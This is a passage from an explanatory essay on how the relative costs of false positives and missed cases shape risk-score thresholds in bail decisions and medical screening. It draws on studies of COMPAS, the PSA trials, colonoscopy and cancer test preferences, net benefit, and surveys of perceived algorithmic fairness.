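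Let *J* be the harm of a period in jail, *C* the harm of the crime, and *p* the probability that the defendant would commit it during that period. Detention causes *J* for certain and prevents *C* with probability *p*. It is therefore justified when

*p* × *C* > *J*, which is the same as *p* > *J* ÷ *C*.

A month in jail and an aggravated assault are equally bad, so *J* ÷ *C* is 1. Even if the defendant were certain to commit the assault, detaining him for the month would prevent only as much harm as it caused.

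This is much stricter than the 50% threshold we get by treating a false positive and a missed case as equally bad. The earlier formula left out any harm from correct decisions, whereas here jail does equal harm to people who would have offended and people who would not. The two formulas agree if *W* is the net benefit of detaining someone who would have offended, *C* − *J*, divided by the harm of detaining someone who would not have, *J*. For the month in jail and the assault, *C* equals *J*, so *W* is zero.

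No risk tool comes close to the certainty this requires. Stevenson and Mayson cite a study of COMPAS in which only 2.5% of the highest-risk group had a new arrest for a violent offence within a month. At that rate, a court would have to hold forty such people for a month to prevent one violent offence, which would be worth it only if the offence were at least forty times as bad as a month in jail.

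This argument has several weak points. Police don't make an arrest for every violent crime, so the real risk is higher than 2.5%. But even if only one violent offence in four led to an arrest, the court would still have to hold ten people to prevent one violent offence. A more serious weakness is that the survey asked about burglary, robbery and assault, but not murder or rape. If someone thinks being murdered is a thousand times as bad as a month in jail, a 0.1% risk of murder would be enough to justify detaining a person for a month.

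Jail is also hard to imagine accurately, as Stevenson and Mayson concede in Inquest's *Choosing Freedom*. They wrote it with Jane Bambauer and Andrea Roth, two legal scholars who had independently invented the same method. They also concede that the method leaves out harm to families and neighbourhoods. The two pairs' results don't fully agree. Bambauer and Roth found that women were more willing than men to suffer an attack to avoid prison, while Stevenson and Mayson found no significant difference between the sexes.

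Stevenson and Mayson find it very difficult to reconcile the presumption of innocence with the common intuition that a defendant isn't an innocent bystander and that his month in detention matters less than his victim's injury. They admit that this intuition is strong, and they suspect that courts discount detainees' welfare without saying so. To justify holding forty people to prevent one assault, a court would have to value each detainee's month at one-fortieth of what the median respondent thought it was worth.

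The respondents who imagined themselves in jail were far more averse to detention than the 575 who chose a ratio for a risk tool. This difference is consistent with preferences depending on stakes, but is weak evidence for it. Only the first group's survey made people think about what they would lose by going to jail, but the surveys also differ in many other ways.

There is very little evidence about what defendants want. The closest substitute comes from the same jail survey. According to The Appeal's *Virtually no one is dangerous enough to justify jail*, nearly a third of respondents said that they or a loved one had been incarcerated, and their median answers were almost identical to everyone else's. This makes it less likely that people are averse to jail only because they don't know what it is like. Still, having a relative who went to jail is different from awaiting your own bail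 hearing, and the survey included no questions about error rates.

Public defenders would be an imperfect guide to whether defendants mind a wrong flag more than a right one. Their duty is to seek each client's release whether or not the flag is right, so they have reason to oppose flags in general, and their opposition would show only that defendants want fewer of them.

### What judges do with a score

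Researchers know more about judges, though mostly about how they decide and less about which mistakes they mind. Virginia requires a risk assessment when courts sentence certain drug and property offenders, so that low-risk offenders can avoid prison. John Monahan, Brandon Garrett and colleagues surveyed the state's judges. Strong majorities agreed that the risk of reoffending should play a part in these sentences and said that the alternatives to prison in their area were inadequate at best. Most opposed having to give written reasons for refusing a low-risk offender an alternative to prison.

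The complaint about alternatives to prison matters because the available alternatives affect how harmful a false negative is relative to a false positive. A judge who can send an offender to a good treatment programme risks less by keeping him out of prison than one who can only send him home. Two judges with the same values could therefore want different thresholds because one works in a poorer county with fewer such programmes.

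Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied how Virginia's judges used risk scores. High scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones, but the study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to rely on the scores less over time. Judges were also consistently lenient towards young defendants, who are more likely to reoffend. A metric based on prediction would count many of these decisions as mistakes, but the judges probably made them on purpose, since courts have long considered young people less to blame.

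Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that risk assessment tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The best evidence on bail comes from two randomised trials of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of jurisdictions use. It scores defendants on their age and criminal history, and a local formula turns the scores into a recommendation. Both trials randomised whether the judge saw the results.

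In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases from the first trial, in Dane County, Wisconsin. They count cash bail as a false positive if the defendant would not have been arrested again when released without it. Nobody can observe these mistakes, but random assignment lets researchers measure how their number changes.

Suppose 2,000 defendants are randomly split into two equal groups, and the judge sees the PSA for only one group. A similar but unknown number of people in each group would have no new arrest if released. If the judge releases 600 such people without the PSA and 620 with it, then the PSA spared about 20 of them from cash bail, whatever the total is. This method works only if the PSA affects defendants solely through the judge's decision, so the researchers didn't tell defendants whether the judge had seen it.

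Seeing the PSA did not significantly change the judge's false positives, missed cases or total mistakes. Ben-Michael and colleagues then asked what would have happened if the court had followed the PSA alone. No cases were decided that way, so they could only calculate a range of possible answers. Even so, the PSA alone would clearly have imposed needless cash bail more often than the judge did, with no significant reduction in missed cases. Llama 3, a language model since surpassed by newer ones, was also harsher than the judge when they gave it the same facts.

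Whether this makes the judge better depends on how bad a false positive is relative to a missed case. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge was clearly preferable to the PSA if a false positive is at least 1.78 times as bad as a missed case (a *W* of about 0.56 or less). The results were inconclusive at higher values of *W*, and never favoured the PSA, even when a missed case was treated as a hundred times as bad as needless bail.

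For new violent crime, the judge had a clear advantage over a wider range, up to a *W* of about 2.9 in a longer preprint by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024). Someone who thinks missing a violent offender is twice as bad as imposing needless bail should therefore still prefer the judge. An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also suggested that the PSA's advice might be unnecessarily severe unless a jurisdiction considers missed court dates and new crimes serious enough. All these results come from interim data for a single county.

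The second trial, in four Utah counties, shows how much depends on the judges. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, report on 9,855 cases there. The percentages below follow from the counts and shares that the two trials published:

| | Dane County, Wisconsin | Four Utah counties |
|---|---|---|
| Judge requires cash bail without seeing the PSA | 25% | 82% |
| Judge requires cash bail after seeing the PSA | 26% | 76% |
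| PSA recommends against simple release | 36% | 35% |

The PSA was about equally strict in Wisconsin and Utah, but the Utah judges were more than three times as likely as the Wisconsin judge to require money bail. In Utah, they worked from paper files, without hearing from the defendant or a lawyer, which may have made them more cautious. A defendant who only wants to go home should prefer that the judge ignore the PSA in Wisconsin and follow it in Utah, whether or not the PSA is more accurate than the judge.

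Imai and colleagues also question what should count as a correct flag. A risk score predicts what a defendant would do if the court simply released him. It doesn't predict whether cash bail would change anything. They distinguish four kinds of defendant:

| | No new arrest with cash bail | New arrest with cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| **No new arrest if simply released** | Safe | Backlash |
| **New arrest if simply released** | Preventable | Hopeless |

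Cash bail prevents a new arrest only in the "preventable" group. It makes no difference for the "hopeless" group, who would be arrested again either way, and it leads to new arrests in the "backlash" group, perhaps because they lose their jobs while in jail. An ordinary risk score counts both the preventable and the hopeless as true positives, so a judge can't conclude from a high positive predictive value that cash bail will protect anyone.

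Their framework can also penalise regret, meaning the thought that a different decision would have turned out well. If a judge imposes bail on a safe defendant, the penalty for regret is added to the penalty for the bail itself. Adding a little regret generally widened the range of cost ratios at which showing judges the PSA came out better in the Utah data, because judges who saw it demanded bail less often. Adding more had a weaker effect, because the formula also penalises releasing someone whom bail would have stopped. These results assume that the researchers could see everything that influenced the judges, which is more plausible in Utah than in most courts because the researchers obtained the files the judges had read.

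### When a flag brings help

A court or county could use the same scores to decide whom to help. Slobogin (2024), in *Preventive Justice*, argues that risk assessment could in theory reduce the number of people in jail and direct treatment to where it is most useful. Suppose the court in the example releases all 1,000 defendants, and the county offers drug treatment or help with housing to everyone the model flags.

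At the low threshold, 280 of the 400 people who would be arrested again get an offer, compared with 200 at the high threshold. Another 180 people get an offer they don't need, but they can turn it down. A defendant who preferred the high threshold when a flag meant jail should now prefer the low one. The 120 people the model missed are now the ones with a complaint, so the false-negative rate becomes the natural metric for defendants to cite.

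If the county has only 272 places, lowering the threshold doesn't add more, so each place given to someone who doesn't need it is unavailable to someone who does. Defendants who need help would therefore have a reason to care about the positive predictive value too.

The public's sympathies may shift in the same direction. In the same experiments, Rude and Shaddy asked other respondents about rewards. Before any mistakes had happened, 54% of those in the first experiment thought it more important to reward deserving people than to avoid rewarding undeserving ones. After the mistakes, 82% wanted to help the deserving people who had missed out. Treatment isn't quite a reward, though. The pattern was also weaker for a programme that only measured people's water use, where the question of who deserved what didn't arise.

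People must be free to refuse the offer. If the court orders treatment and jails anyone who misses an appointment, a flag can again lead to jail, and the 180 people who don't need treatment have a serious complaint. Using one score for both treatment and jail decisions may also make defendants' answers unreliable for either purpose. A defendant filling in a questionnaire about his drug use has a reason to admit to it if a high score leads to treatment and to hide it if a high score leads to jail, and he may not know which it will be.

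High risk is also an imperfect guide to who would benefit from help. Some people will be arrested again whatever help they get, while others at moderate risk might need only a bus pass to get to court. A county that wanted to prevent as many arrests as possible would look for people whom help would keep from being arrested, as in the "preventable" group, who may not have the highest scores.

When a prediction is used to offer treatment, the people it misses are much easier to identify than people who are detained needlessly. If someone accepts treatment and is not arrested again, nobody can tell whether he needed it, but unneeded treatment does him little harm. Someone who was not offered treatment and is then arrested again can point to the arrest as evidence that he needed help, though the arrest doesn't show that the help would have worked.

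## Medical diagnosis: patients, clinicians and screening programmes

Medical tests normally work like the offers of treatment just described, so patients, clinicians and the programmes that pay for testing all want the test to be right. They can still disagree about how many false alarms to accept for each case of disease found, because false alarms and missed cases affect them differently.

### What each mistake costs

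A false alarm causes the patient worry and leads to further tests, some of which can injure her. Regular screening makes false alarms common. California Healthline's *MAMMOGRAMS* reports an older American estimate that nearly half of women who have a mammogram every year for ten years will get at least one false alarm, and that almost one in five will have an unnecessary biopsy. A missed diagnosis is rarer, but it delays treatment and may lead to the patient's death.

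False alarms mean extra work for clinicians, and on a hospital ward too many of them can also lead to missed cases. Staff who have to check six false alerts for every true one, as with Epic's sepsis model at the Tufts hospitals, may start to ignore alerts, a problem that clinicians call alarm fatigue.

*Preferences for multi-cancer tests (MCTs) in primary care* (Buckell, Madyiwa and colleagues, 2025) cites American focus groups in which clinicians wanted accurate tests to avoid malpractice and patients wanted them to avoid anxiety. Clinicians may be sued for missing a disease, and patients' reactions may also push them towards more testing. Research on lung cancer screening suggests that radiologists who recommend less testing than an AI system may lose patients' confidence, while those who recommend more may not.

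A screening programme has to pay for and staff every follow-up test. If a bowel scan wrongly flags 5% of 5,000 healthy people, the programme needs 250 extra appointments, and someone with symptoms may have to wait longer. A patient thinking about her own result has no reason to consider how long others wait, so we expect patients to tolerate more false alarms than the programme does. Clinicians are harder to predict because false alarms add to their work, but missed diagnoses can lead to lawsuits.

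### How many colonoscopies for one cancer?

In a discrete choice experiment, people repeatedly choose between hypothetical options, such as two tests, that differ in a few features. Researchers use the pattern of choices to estimate how much of one feature people would give up to get more of another.

Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013) studied CT colonography in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*. CT colonography is a bowel scan that can show cancers and polyps, the growths from which most bowel cancers develop. Anyone with a suspicious scan needs a colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera into the bowel. The researchers told respondents that colonoscopy perforates the bowel in 1 case in 500.

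Respondents chose between a standard scan, which detected 85% of cancers, and a hypothetical "enhanced" scan, which detected 95%. About 10 in 5,000 people have bowel cancer, so the enhanced scan would find one more cancer per 5,000 people. Its specificity varied between questions, from 95% (the same as the standard scan) down to 10%, which would produce up to 4,250 more false positives per 5,000 people. The researchers looked for the specificity at which each person switched back to the standard scan. A second set of questions dealt with polyps, which about a quarter of people have.

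They analysed answers from 72 patients, who were at the hospital for scans unrelated to cancer, and 50 healthcare professionals:

| | Patients | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Extra false positives accepted for one more cancer (median) | 4,250 | 1,250 |
| Extra false positives accepted for one more person with polyps (median) | 22 | 6 |
| Chose the enhanced scan for cancer however many false positives it gave | 38% | 6% |

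The polyp figures look a little too high because the calculation seems to apply the loss of specificity to all 5,000 people instead of the 3,750 without polyps. Correcting this gives about 16.5 for patients and 4.5 for professionals. With or without the correction, patients accepted more than three times as many false positives as professionals.

For cancer, the real gap could be larger. The patients' median of 4,250 was also the highest number offered, so the experiment can't show how much higher they would have gone. The patients in the last row of the table, whom Boone and colleagues call non-traders, never reached a limit. If another ten patients had been non-traders, more than half would have been beyond the scale and there would have been no median to report.

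Some of these views were not very firm. When someone accepted even the worst version of the enhanced scan, the software showed extra slides about the harms of false positives. About a third of the people who saw these slides in the cancer questions (16 of 47) then changed their minds, although the introduction had already covered unnecessary colonoscopies and perforation.

All the patients were 55 or older, while 49 of the 50 professionals were younger. The professionals were also much richer and had stayed in education longer. Among the patients, the non-traders were older and poorer than the rest and had left school earlier. Age or education might therefore explain part of the gap between patients and professionals.

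Everyone, including the professionals, was asked to imagine being at average risk and having the scan themselves. If the professionals did so, concerns about lawsuits or workload can't explain their answers. Their answers may instead reflect greater knowledge of colonoscopy, since the group included gastroenterologists, bowel surgeons and screening nurses.

### What the ratios imply

A ratio of 4,250 to 1 has consequences that the respondents may not have noticed. If false positives matter so little, why bother with a scan? The programme could offer everyone a colonoscopy straight away. Suppose, generously, that colonoscopy never misses a cancer. For 5,000 people, 10 of whom have cancer, the options are:

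| Policy | Cancers found | Unnecessary colonoscopies |
|---|---|---|
| No screening | 0 | 0 |
| Standard scan | 8.5 | 250 |
| Enhanced scan at the professionals' limit | 9.5 | 1,497 |
| Enhanced scan at the patients' limit | 9.5 | 4,491 |
| Colonoscopy for everyone | 10 | 4,990 |

Compared with no screening, giving everyone a colonoscopy leads to 499 unnecessary procedures per cancer found (4,990 ÷ 10). Both groups accepted far more than that, so if no scan existed, both should want the whole population to have a colonoscopy.

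But the standard scan exists and already finds most of the cancers. Replacing it with colonoscopy for everyone would find 1.5 more cancers but lead to about 4,740 more unnecessary procedures, or roughly 3,160 per extra cancer. That is well above the professionals' limit of 1,250, so they should keep the scan. The median patient should go straight to colonoscopy, because the patients' limit is higher than 3,160.

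The threshold formula gives the same result. A *W* of 4,250 corresponds to a threshold of about 0.024%, which is below the cancer risk of about 0.032% that remains after a clear standard scan. The median patient should therefore want a colonoscopy whatever the scan shows, so the scan is pointless. The same is true for polyps, because colonoscopy for everyone leads to about 13 unnecessary procedures per extra person found, which is below the patients' limit but above the professionals'.

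Patients might be happy to have a colonoscopy without a scan first, as many Americans do. But the experiment did not offer that option, and the respondents might have rejected it. Finding one more cancer, which treatment might not cure, would take 4,250 unnecessary colonoscopies. At the perforation rate the respondents were given, these would perforate eight or nine bowels.

Another possibility is that people responded to the percentages rather than to the numbers of people. To gain 10 points of sensitivity, the median professional gave up 25 points of specificity for cancer and 15 for polyps, and the median patient gave up 85 and 55. The answers for cancer and polyps are fairly close in percentage points, but they differ by a factor of about 200 when converted to numbers of people, mainly because cancer is so much rarer. A cancer is certainly worse than a polyp, and may even be about 200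 times worse, but someone who considered only the percentages would have produced a huge ratio for cancer without having any view about how many colonoscopies are worth doing to find one cancer.

An earlier American survey of 479 women also found a very high tolerance for false positives in mammograms. To save one life, 63% would accept at least 500 false positives, and 37% would accept at least 10,000. Boone and colleagues describe this as 500 false positives per missed cancer, but the women were weighing false positives against lives saved. Since finding a cancer early doesn't always save a life, the number they would accept per cancer would be lower.

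Among the 76 women who had already had a false positive, 39% would have tolerated 10,000 or more, almost the same share as in the whole group, so inexperience with false alarms doesn't seem to explain the high numbers. These surveys are good evidence that people think a missed cancer is much worse than a false alarm, but poor evidence for any particular value of *W*.

### When clinicians worry more about missed cancers

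In Buckell and colleagues' experiments, clinicians gave missed cancers more relative weight than lay people did. The experiments were about multi-cancer tests, which look for signs of many cancers at once, often in a blood sample. In England, 251 general practitioners (GPs) and 1,005 members of the public each made 12 choices between pairs of hypothetical tests for patients with symptoms. The tests differed in predictive values and other features, such as the number of cancers they covered.

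Suppose a clear result leaves a 0.1% risk of cancer with one test (a negative predictive value of 99.9%) and a 4% risk with another (96%). The second test's positive predictive value had to be 12.5 percentage points higher for the public to like the two tests equally, and 32.4 points higher for GPs to do so.

Buckell and colleagues used predictive values because their lay advisers, four members of the public, found sensitivity and specificity hard to understand however the researchers explained them, and found predictive values easier. But seeing both predictive values at once confused people in the pilot study, so each public participant saw only one, while the GPs saw both. No public participant therefore chose between fewer false alarms and fewer missed cancers, and the researchers inferred the 12.5 points by combining the two halves of the sample.

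The two questionnaires also differed in wording. GPs saw a cancer risk of 4% after a negative test, while the public read that the test would be wrong "Rarely (40 out of 1000 times)". The word "rarely" may have reassured people. The researchers adjusted statistically for differences between the questionnaires, but that can't show what people would have chosen if they had read the same words.

Predictive values may be easier to understand, but they hide how many cancers a test misses. Suppose that 70 of 1,000 patients with symptoms have cancer, and start from a test with a positive predictive value of 40%. The exchange rates then imply the following:

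| | Patients flagged | False positives | Missed cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test (predictive values 40% and 99.9%) | 173 | 104 | 1 |
| Equally good for GPs (72.4% and 96%) | 44 | 12 | 38 |
| Equally good for the public (52.5% and 96%) | 62 | 29 | 38 |

On these figures, the average GP would be indifferent between a test that misses 1 of 70 cancers and one that misses 38 of them. Probably few GPs would agree to this if they saw the counts. Only 7% of these patients had cancer to begin with, so a 4% risk after a clear result is less reassuring than it sounds.

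For GPs, the second test avoids 92 false positives and misses 37 more cancers, which gives a *W* of about 2.5. The same calculation for the public gives about 2. Other starting points would change these numbers somewhat, but they would still be far below the thousands in the bowel cancer experiment. Searching the whole body for a cancer may be worse than having one colonoscopy, but surely not hundreds of times worse. Much of the difference in *W* probably comes from the way the researchers presented the errors.

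GPs gave missed cancers more weight than the public did, whereas Boone and colleagues' professionals gave them less weight than patients did. Buckell and colleagues suggest that GPs did so because, above all, they don't want to have to take back an all-clear. A GP who wrongly reassures someone may face a complaint, while hospital staff do most of the work that follows a false alarm. Some of Boone and colleagues' professionals perform colonoscopies and see what goes wrong. This would fit the idea that people's preferences depend on what is at stake for them. But GPs may also have been quicker to realise how many cancers a 4% risk implies, and the two experiments differed in the disease, the patients and the measures. We can't separate these explanations with the data we have.

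Muth, Neubauer and colleagues (2021), in *What would an 'ideal' glaucoma examination be like?*, found that patients and clinicians differed little, with both groups giving sensitivity more than twice the weight of specificity. They asked 41 glaucoma patients and 32 hospital staff, nearly all of them eye doctors, to grade hypothetical eye examinations. Sensitivity accounted for 32% of the patients' grades and specificity for 13%, compared with 41% and 18% for the staff. The patients cared more about price than about specificity. Both samples were too small by the researchers' own rule of thumb, which called for about 72 people in each group.

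Members of the public also differed a lot in Buckell and colleagues' survey. People with more knowledge and experience of cancer were much more put off by a low positive predictive value than others were. People over 65 were less put off, which matches the older non-traders in the bowel cancer experiment.

### Preferences about errors by AI

Researchers have begun to use discrete choice experiments to study preferences about diagnostic AI. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies that used this method for AI in health care. Respondents cared most about effectiveness in 17 of the 30 applications covered. A developer can't learn from this result whether to reduce false alarms or missed cases.

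A French experiment measured separately how much people value sensitivity and specificity. Rafaï, Davin-Casalena and colleagues (2025), in *Public hesitancy for AI-based detection of neurodegenerative diseases in France*, asked 1,017 adults to choose between tests that predict diseases such as Alzheimer's. Some tests analysed saliva, while others used AI to analyse the person's health records. On average, people would pay €2.30 for one more point of sensitivity and €2.60 for one more point of specificity.

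Respondents valued avoiding a missed case about 12 times as much as avoiding a false alarm, although they may seem to have minded the two mistakes about equally. The difference arises because the disease is uncommon. The researchers told respondents that the average risk was 7%. Among 1,000 people at that risk, one point of sensitivity avoids 0.7 missed cases, while one point of specificity avoids 9.3 false alarms.

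It isn't clear that respondents intended a *W* of 12. Someone who values a percentage point of sensitivity and a percentage point of specificity equally will have a *W* of about 13 when 7% of people have the disease, and of 499 when 0.2% do. Their figure may therefore mostly reflect how common the disease is. Respondents who did better on a short reasoning test were willing to pay €3.59 for a point of specificity, compared with €1.98 for the others. As with the Americans who chose a ratio for a recidivism tool, skill with numbers may affect what looks like a moral preference.

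The French experiment also tested whether people's preferences depend on what can be done about the disease. A randomly chosen half of the respondents read that the disease was preventable and treatable, and the rest read that it was inevitable and incurable. Missing a disease does much more harm when it can be treated, so the first group should have cared more about sensitivity. The experiment detected no such difference. This counts against the theory that people choose a metric based on what is at stake for them, although respondents may just have focused on the numbers and forgotten the description of the disease.

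The respondents did care whether a test used AI. They would pay €36 to have a saliva test instead of an AI analysis of their health records. They would pay the same amount for nearly 16 percentage points of sensitivity, so at the same price and specificity, they would prefer a saliva test that finds 70% of cases to an AI test that finds 85%. They would pay €95 to hear the result from their family doctor instead of a private company. Rafaï and colleagues interpret these sums as the value people put on the privacy of their medical data.

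The survey dates from October 2022, and attitudes to AI may have changed since then. Information can also change attitudes. *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a survey of Australian women, notes that its explanation of AI may have affected the answers. Few of the women knew that two readers already check each mammogram.

### Building *W* into the score

Medical statisticians have a measure that includes the cost ratio, called net benefit. It counts the true positives and subtracts a fraction of the false positives, where the fraction is 1 ÷ *W*:

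net benefit = (true positives − false positives ÷ *W*) ÷ number of patients.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use this estimate to choose between conservative surgery and a more extensive operation. Experts often recommend the more extensive operation when the probability is at least 10%, which implies a *W* of 9, meaning that they would accept up to nine unnecessary extensive operations to avoid missing one cancer.

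The test data came from 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. At the 10% threshold, ADNEX flagged 414 of these women and 164 of the others:

| Who has the bigger operation | True positives | False positives | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everybody | 434 | 460 | (434 − 460 ÷ 9) ÷ 894 = 0.43 |
| Women whom ADNEX flags | 414 | 164 | (414 − 164 ÷ 9) ÷ 894 = 0.44 |

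ADNEX has a small but worthwhile advantage over operating on everyone. Among these 894 women, using it avoids 296 unnecessary major operations but misses 20 cancers. If avoiding nine unnecessary operations is worth as much as finding one cancer, avoiding 296 is worth as much as finding about 33. Subtracting the 20 missed cancers leaves a net gain equivalent to finding 13 more cancers with no extra unnecessary surgery.

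Someone with a *W* above 14.8 (296 ÷ 20) would rather operate on everybody than use ADNEX at this threshold, but a 10% threshold is wrong for that person anyway. A decision curve avoids this mismatch by plotting net benefit with the threshold matched to *W* at each point. It has one line for the model, one for treating everybody and one for treating nobody.

In discussions, clinicians from several countries gave a range of reasonable thresholds for ADNEX, from 5% to 40%, which corresponds to a *W* between 19 and 1.5. Throughout this range, the model had a higher net benefit than either simple policy. Two surgeons can therefore agree to use ADNEX even if one thinks a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary operation and the other thinks it is 1.5 times as bad, although they would flag different women. If two models' lines cross within the range, people whose values of *W* fall on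 opposite sides of the crossing should choose different models.

Someone has to choose the range of thresholds that a decision curve covers, and for ADNEX that range came from clinicians. Boone and colleagues ask whether the weights should come from clinicians, who know most about the tests, or from society, which undergoes the tests and pays for them, but they leave the question open. The answer could matter a great deal, because a graph for their median patient would need to include a threshold of about 0.024%, far below any the clinicians considered for ADNEX.

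The guidance by Van Calster and colleagues covers 32 performance measures, and its final version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in December 2025. It recommends that every study of a predictive model for medical decisions report four things:

- the AUC
- a calibration plot, which compares predicted risks with what happened
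- a measure of clinical usefulness, such as net benefit with a decision curve
- a plot of the predicted risks for people with and without the disease

Accuracy isn't on the list, partly because a model can become more accurate, at most of the thresholds doctors would use, by giving worse probabilities. Van Calster and colleagues call measures that allow this improper. ADNEX underestimated the risk in these data, where there were 23% more cancers than it predicted. When the researchers corrected its probabilities, accuracy at the 10% threshold got worse. The higher probabilities put more women above the threshold, so the corrected model missed fewer cancers but gave more false alarms. Anyone with a *W* of 9 should welcome that exchange, but accuracy gives a false alarm the same weight as a missed cancer.

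Sensitivity and specificity are optional in the guidance. Van Calster and colleagues also object to fixed targets such as "at least 90% sensitivity". Two hospitals with different patients could need very different thresholds to reach such a target, even if their doctors agreed on how bad a missed cancer is.

### When one patient wants opposite mistakes

Net benefit assumes that a flag leads to one particular decision. But some medical results affect several decisions, and the same mistake can help a patient in one and hurt them in another.

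In lung-function tests, for example, the patient blows into a machine, and software compares the amount of air with what a healthy person would produce. For decades the expected amount depended on race as well as on age, sex and height. It was lower for Black patients, so they had to have weaker lungs than otherwise similar white patients to count as impaired. Race-neutral equations, which appeared in 2022, raise the expected amount for Black patients and lower it for white patients. Mass General Brigham's *Efforts underway to end race based lung function assessments* reports that this hospital group and the University of California, San Francisco have switched to them.

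In an invented example, a Black veteran with a lung condition from his military service wants to become a firefighter. He can blow out 2.8 litres in one second. The old equation predicts 3.8 litres, so he reaches 74% of the predicted amount. The new one predicts 4.1 litres, so he reaches only 68%. Under the rules of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, the new result raises his disability rating from 10% to 30%, which brings higher payments. But it also disqualifies him under a common standard for firefighters, which excludes anyone below 70%.

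Researchers estimated in 2024 that such changes could raise yearly disability payments to Black veterans by about 17%, or $1.1 billion, and lower payments to white veterans by about $0.5 billion. About 750,000 Black adults could lose eligibility for firefighting jobs, and about 1.3 million white adults could gain it, though most of these people would never apply. The Department of Veterans Affairs has questioned the study's estimates, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator*.

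The usual performance measures don't help to choose between the equations, because both predicted symptoms, hospital stays and deaths about equally well, with AUCs differing by around 0.01 or less. The equations differ mainly in which patients they class as impaired. For Black patients, the new equation generally catches more real disease but gives more false alarms, and for white patients it does the reverse. Nobody yet knows how many of the Black patients it newly classes as impaired have an undetected disease.

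If the veteran is healthy, a false positive helps him when he claims benefits and hurts him when he applies to be a firefighter. If he is ill, a missed impairment loses him money but lets him get the job. In Paulus and Kent's terms, both uses of the test are polar, but in opposite directions. The test could also matter if he ever needs surgery for lung cancer. In one study, surgeons were less likely to recommend an operation for Black patients when they saw race-neutral results. That could spare a man with weak lungs dangerous complications, or deny a cure to a man with otherwise healthy lungs, so he would want an accurate result for this decision.

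## What people choose when shown competing models

The surveys on cost ratios and the experiments with patients asked people to trade false positives against missed cases. Other researchers have shown people two or more models and asked which is fairer or better. Most of these experiments compare the models' results for Black and white people, so respondents have to decide both which mistakes matter and which measure should be equal across groups.

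### Which algorithm is more discriminatory?

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause preregistered two predictions for *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (2019). With the COMPAS dispute in mind, they expected most people to want equal false-positive or false-negative rates in crime prediction. In medicine, they expected people to want equal accuracy, because medical researchers have experimented so often on white men that the results may not hold for everyone else.

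Each scenario had 100 participants, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each question showed ten imaginary people, with their race, their sex and their actual outcome (whether they committed a new crime in one scenario, whether they had skin cancer in the other). The predictions of two algorithms with the same overall accuracy appeared below them. Participants said which algorithm was more discriminatory and explained why.

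The researchers wanted to know which of four fairness criteria best fitted each person's answers:

- demographic parity, meaning that the algorithm flags an equal share of each group
- equal accuracy
- equal false-negative rates
- equal false discovery rates, where the false discovery rate is 1 minus the positive predictive value

In simulations, it took at least 600 answers to identify a person's criterion when questions were chosen at random from the 9,262 possible ones. The researchers therefore used a program that picks each question based on earlier answers and needs only about 20. The program starts by giving each of the four criteria a probability of 25%. It assumes that people usually, but not always, choose the algorithm with the bigger gap between groups on the number they care about. Suppose that a believer in demographic parity would choose algorithm 1 on some question 80% of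 the time, while believers in the other three criteria would choose it half the time. If the participant chooses algorithm 1, the probability of demographic parity rises to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5), or 35%. The program then looks for the question that should best separate the criteria that are still plausible.

At the end, a participant counted as matched if one criterion had a probability above 80%:

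| Criterion | Crime prediction | Skin cancer prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 80% | 73% |
| Equal accuracy | 0% | 3% |
| Equal false-negative rates | 4% | 0% |
| Equal false discovery rates | 2% | 0% |
| No match | 14% | 24% |

Both predictions were badly wrong. Demographic parity counts even a perfect algorithm as unfair if one group reoffends more often than another. One participant noticed this problem and asked, "is it discriminatory to predict correctly?" The result varied little between groups of participants. In the crime scenario, demographic parity fitted the choices of 82% of white participants and 72% of the others, a difference Srivastava and colleagues didn't consider significant.

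The method can only find the best fit among the criteria it includes, and the original four did not include equal false-positive rates, the criterion behind ProPublica's complaint. Srivastava and colleagues therefore ran another version, with 50 people per scenario, that replaced demographic parity with equal false-positive rates and equal false omission rates (the share of unflagged people who have the outcome). About half of the participants now matched none of the criteria, which the researchers took as further support for demographic parity.

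The choices that did match a definition of fairness were closer to the original predictions. In the crime scenario, 32% of participants fitted equal false-positive rates, 18% fitted equal false-negative rates, and nobody fitted any other definition. In the cancer scenario, equal accuracy was the most common match, at 28%. This isn't strong evidence for the predictions either, because an algorithm that flags more people in one group will usually also have a higher false-positive rate there. Someone who cared only about the share flagged could easily have been counted as favouring equal false-positive rates.

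In a smaller check, 20 people saw the gap between groups already calculated for each criterion. Demographic parity still fitted the choices of 17 people in the crime scenario, but only 9 in the cancer scenario. Srivastava and colleagues describe this as a majority in both scenarios, but 9 of 20 is less than half. The preference for demographic parity in medicine may therefore depend on people having to calculate the gaps themselves.

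### Accuracy when the harm is greater

Srivastava and colleagues also predicted that people would care more about accuracy, and less about equality, when mistakes do more harm. They asked participants which of three models was morally most desirable:

| Model | Overall accuracy | Accuracy for women | Accuracy for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 89% | 99% |
| 2 | 91% | 90% | 92% |
| 3 | 86% | 86% | 86% |

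In the medical scenarios, the models predicted either skin cancer or the severity of flu symptoms. In the criminal justice scenarios, the predictions affected either prison time or the bail amount. Participants gave more weight to accuracy in the cancer and prison versions, as hypothesized.

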